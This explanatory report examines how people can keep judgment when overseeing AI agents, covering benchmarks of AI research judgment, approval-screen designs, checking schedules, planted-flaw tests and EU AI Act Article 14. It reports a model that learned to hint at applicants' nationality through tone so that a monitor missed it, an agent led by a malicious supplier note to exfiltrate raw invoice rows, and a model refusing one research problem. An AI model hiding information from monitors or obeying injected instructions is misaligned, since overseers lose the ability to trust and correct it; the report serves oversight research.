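If people become worse at judging plans, another AI could judge the plans instead. An AI reviewer doesn't lose concentration after fifty requests, and it could check every place where the company keeps a backup. Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI judges research, a demanding kind of planning.

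*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. It gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. It had up to 40 hours on a powerful chip to get the best score it could. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, to do the same without AI advice, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

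They measured how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

efficiency = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

A model that takes 10 hours on a problem that takes an expert 20 has an efficiency of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

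In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research that experienced researchers had scored. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

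Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model can therefore be good at carrying out long tasks without having good judgment of this kind.

The two tests' findings are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to score. They scored models by what the models' experiments achieved, and the models could see each result and try again. Baig and colleagues gave models one chance to judge an untried proposal and scored the answers by agreement with experts. An overseer reviewing the storage plan is closer to the second test, because she has to decide before she can see the outcome.

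But a model that disagrees with experts may still be right. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which researchers felt strongly confident and gave clearly different scores. Even confident experts can share a mistaken view of which research will succeed. Whether a three-month-old backup will exist under the storage plan, however, is a matter of fact, and an AI reviewer might establish it more reliably than it can predict experts' preferences.

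Less reassuringly, Fable 5 may have done much worse when both proposals answered the same question, as they would if an overseer were comparing two plans for the same goal. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, though 18 pairs is a very small sample. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question. A reviewer with this habit could approve the storage plan because it does exactly what the manager asked and cuts the bill.

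Models also have trouble deciding how to proceed during long tasks. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the average accuracy of 14 models ranged from 35.9% to 58.1%, depending on the kind of choice. The lowest and highest averages both came from engineering tasks, so a reviewer that does well on one kind of engineering decision may do badly on another.

Using a more capable reviewer creates another problem, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with loan decisions. They trained a model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. In their invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A separate monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch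 it.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine asking a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, to judge such a summary. The traders might notice the hint and correctly predict that the decision would score well, without telling anyone that the model had cheated. An AI reviewer could fail in the same way if its job were to predict whether a plan will succeed by the company's measure. It would correctly predict that the storage plan would cut the bill, but the company would still lose its old backups.

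A company can ask its AI reviewer a better question, such as which backups will still exist in three months. But someone has to think of that question and recognise a poor answer, which takes much of the same judgment. AI reviewers could therefore greatly reduce the number of plans that people have to examine, but people would still have to examine the ones where the reviewer may be wrong.

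## Interfaces, practice and rules that could preserve judgment

Designers, employers and legislators could protect overseers' judgment in several ways. Researchers have tried some of these measures on people, mostly with decisions that take no more than a few minutes. Others are still proposals.

| What the measure should protect | Measure | Evidence so far | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking during a task | Deciding, waiting or asking before seeing advice | Several experiments with mixed results | Up to 30 seconds a decision |
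| Judging a proposed plan | Answering a question about the plan before accepting it | One experiment with conflicting analyses | Unclear |
| Supervising an agent | Approval screens that show combined consequences | One small experiment | About 17 seconds more per request |
| Supervising an agent | Reports that link the agent's decisions to evidence | Tests on AI monitors | Unknown for people |
| Supervising an agent | A calculated schedule of checks | One experiment | Saved about 36 seconds a task |
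| Keeping skill | Regular work without AI, rotation | Proposals with indirect evidence | Probably hours a week |
| Noticing lost skill | Planted flaws | Mostly a proposal | A full review for each flaw |

### Deciding before the advice appears

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its advice at once. Under the three designs, others had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

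When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing undid a little under half of the harm from bad advice. The three forcing designs worked about equally well.

Across all questions, however, people with forcing designs did no better than those who saw the advice immediately (57% against 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. People apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. Forcing is still worthwhile when wrongly approving an action would do much more damage than wrongly rejecting it, as with deleting customer records.

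Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less on average, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence of a conflict between comfort and accuracy. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* thinks professionals in medicine or law may accept such designs, while users of consumer products typically abandon them.

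Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. This holds for the complete answer. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Predicting violence is closer to an overseer's work than choosing an ingredient, because nobody can look up a future outcome.

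### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions about whole plans. In the summer of 2025, 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

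Asking about assumptions seems well suited to the storage plan, whose third step assumes that the second site will keep its copies. People who answered a question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered a "what if" question accepted the most, although participants found "what if" more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend asking about assumptions, but neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed".

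In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question instead cut the odds of a correct verdict by about half. This analysis also reverses the finding that people did worse on flawed plans than on sound ones, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong verdicts backwards in one of the two analyses. Until someone explains the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

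Making people write down their reasons has shown clearer benefits. In a randomised experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (2026), requiring students to justify adopting an AI's suggested revisions to their academic writing made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. But some wrote superficial justifications, and others knew too little about the subject to judge. An overseer who has lost her knowledge of billing would also know too little to judge, however carefully she wrote her reasons.

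In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), every design that made people do more of the thinking raised mental demand and effort compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Many of these designs felt like more work than writing without AI, which leaves people little reason to use them.

How much time people have also matters. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which early access to AI helped people think critically under time pressure but could hinder them when they had enough time. An overseer with forty plans waiting for review may gain nothing from having to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion.

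Employers could instead pay for accuracy. Shaw and Nave could not separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied the money at stake. People with money at stake sought and followed AI advice less often and were more accurate. However, access to AI still made them far less willing to withhold an answer, even though its advice was usually wrong. That is a serious weakness in an overseer, who will often need to say that they can't yet judge a plan.

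### Showing what an approval would complete

Thinking harder about a request doesn't help much if the request leaves out what the overseer needs to know. For example, the storage agent's request to close the second site leaves out the earlier deletion.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed for this problem. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to the company's auditor. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user allows both the tool and the recipient.

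The new screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment made from raw invoice rows. This statement doesn't depend on the agent's own account because a separate program records what the agent does, and the reviewer can open the record of each event behind it.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

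| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and the full history in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

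Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an adjusted 8 percentage points, but the interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, as the flaw in the storage plan does, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens.

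The manager also never told the storage agent to keep old backups, so the screen could not quote such an instruction. Even so, a sentence such as "After this action, no backup older than 30 days will remain" would give the overseer a much easier question to answer than the agent's own reason does.

If she took 33 seconds over each of the agent's 200 actions, approvals would take nearly two hours, compared with 54 minutes with short descriptions. It would make more sense to use the screen only for actions with serious consequences and let software stop the clearest violations. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring program block actions automatically, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and finished 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

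### Linking the agent's decisions to evidence

After an agent acts, the overseer needs to know what it did. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the agent's plan for this, although an agent can depart from its plan.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a program that groups each request in the record with the actions and responses that followed, and links every item to its place in the original. An AI monitor reads the groups and picks out decisions that a person should check. For the storage agent, a useful finding would be that it failed to set the rule for keeping monthly backups, with a link to the archive's error message.

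Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something. Eight AI models read the record up to the objection and tried to identify the decision that led to it. The method raised the scores of seven models, but the best score was only about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also describe five research projects in which people used such reports, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors. This effect needs testing, because the checklist display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

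Overseers could check an agent's decisions while they wait for it to finish. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a side panel that lists choices the agent has made without asking. The 16 participants spent less time on other things while they waited and noticed decisions they had forgotten to specify. But the panel also made the work feel more demanding, especially when its suggestions looked many steps ahead.

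### How often to check

An overseer who checks too rarely may have to redo a lot of work, and one who checks too often might as well do the task herself. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, offer a mathematical model, published at a 2026 conference, for finding the schedule that takes the least time. It uses the chance that the agent carries out each step correctly and four amounts of time:

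- confirm: seeing whether the work so far is right
- diagnose: going through the steps since the last check until she finds the first mistake
- correct: telling the agent what to do instead
- redo: waiting while the agent repeats its work from the mistake onwards

For the steps between one check and the next, the expected time is

confirm + the sum, over each step, of (chance that the first mistake is there) × (diagnose + correct + redo)

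The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and compares the possible schedules.

Suppose the storage agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each of its four steps and never makes more than one. Confirming takes 2 minutes, diagnosing takes 1 minute a step, and redoing takes 10 minutes a step. Correcting takes the same time under every schedule, so we can leave it out.

If the overseer checks only at the end, a mistake at the first step takes 41 minutes to fix, 1 to diagnose and 40 to redo. Mistakes at the second, third and fourth steps take 32, 23 and 14 minutes. The expected time for checking and fixing mistakes is 2 + 0.1 × (41 + 32 + 23 + 14) = 13 minutes. If she checks after the second and fourth steps, the expected time is 4 + 0.1 × (21 + 12 + 21 + 12) = 10.6 minutes. If she checks after every step, it is 8 + 0.1 × (4 × 11) = 12.4 minutes, so checking twice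 takes the least time of the three schedules.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the schedule. It reduced task time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but tasks took slightly longer with it when the mistake came late.

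The model includes only time. In the storage example, the second check comes after the agent has closed the second site, when redoing the work cannot restore the old backups. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of loss to the model and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, but they have not tested either idea. If there is a 1% chance that closing the site, the fourth step, is a mistake, and the mistake would lose the company 100 hours of work, a two-minute check beforehand that catches it saves nearly an hour on average.

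A harder problem is that, in the model, each step is right or wrong on its own. The storage agent could carry out all four steps exactly as described and still destroy the backups. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that once an agent gets 99% of its steps right, the best schedule is a single check at the end. The model therefore suits mistakes in carrying out a plan, but people who follow it could check least often on the agents whose remaining flaws are in the plan itself.

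### Practice, rotation and planted flaws

None of these interfaces restores a skill an overseer has already lost. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, share long tasks in shifts and take enforced breaks. They base these proposals on research into other kinds of work, and nobody appears to have tested whether any of these practices preserves an overseer's judgment of plans.

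The indirect evidence for unaided work is modest. Alternating between the slide rule and the tablet seemed to help the student flight planners, but the experiment was too small to show that it protected their skill. In the illustrative model of skill, an engineer who does a quarter of her work unaided, rather than a tenth, settles at a skill of 0.40 instead of 0.18. In a 40-hour week, she would switch six hours of work from aided to unaided. If that work takes 50% longer without AI, the company pays for three extra hours a week.

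In a quicker exercise, the overseer would write down what the company will have after a plan's last step before she reads the agent's explanation, and then compare the two. This would take a few minutes per plan and let her practise the skill she needs. She should also be told which consequences she missed, since feedback on how people planned improved their later planning in Callaway and colleagues' experiments. No one has tried this exercise with overseers of agents.

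Breaks can relieve the fatigue that Anthropic's testers seemed to show, and rotation could let overseers practice their own judgment again if it moves them to unassisted work. But each handover takes time because the next person has to learn what the agent has already done.

An employer could test whether an overseer's judgment is weakening by inserting known errors into an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

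Planting known flaws in AI suggestions is the most promising proposal for long-horizon judgment, because it supplies feedback that ordinary work lacks. The overseer can find out within minutes that she missed a flaw, and the employer knows how many flaws there were. The planted flaws would have to resemble the ones that matter, because an overseer who catches every command with the wrong folder in it may still approve a flawed storage plan.

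Measuring one person's skill this way takes a lot of time. If an overseer catches 7 of 10 planted flaws, her true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If she catches 35 of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%, but reviewing 50 fake plans at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. An employer could get a useful average sooner by combining a team's results. Somebody also has to write believable flawed plans and make sure the agent never carries them out.

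Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Overseers might then reject anything unusual to protect their scores. Employers would notice this only if they also counted the sound plans that overseers reject, as Hossain and colleagues did with harmless requests.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act does not require any of these particular measures. Article 14, its main provision on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, including those that companies use to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. It would therefore cover a tool like the one Dell'Acqua gave his recruiters, but probably not the engineer's coding assistant or an agent that tidies a company's storage.

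Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

Awareness may not protect overseers much. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study would not have known from a general warning which part of the route to examine. Mitchell and colleagues criticize rules of this kind more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether people realistically can do it.

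When these duties start depends on whether a proposed postponement became law. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the postponement became law before August 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14 at the end of 2026. Otherwise, most high-risk systems have had to comply since August. Companies can check which dates apply in the current consolidated text of the Act.

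On either timetable, neither Article 14 nor the related duties of companies that use these systems require anyone to measure overseers' skill. Article 26 requires those companies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test, minimum score or date for reassessment. A company could therefore send its overseers on a course, record their attendance, and never find out how many of the system's mistakes they catch.

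Aviation has stricter rules, and airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks. But these checks can miss a skill that has faded, as Casner's 747 pilots showed when they had to navigate by radio beacon. If legislators require tests for overseers, those tests would need to include plans whose harm comes later.
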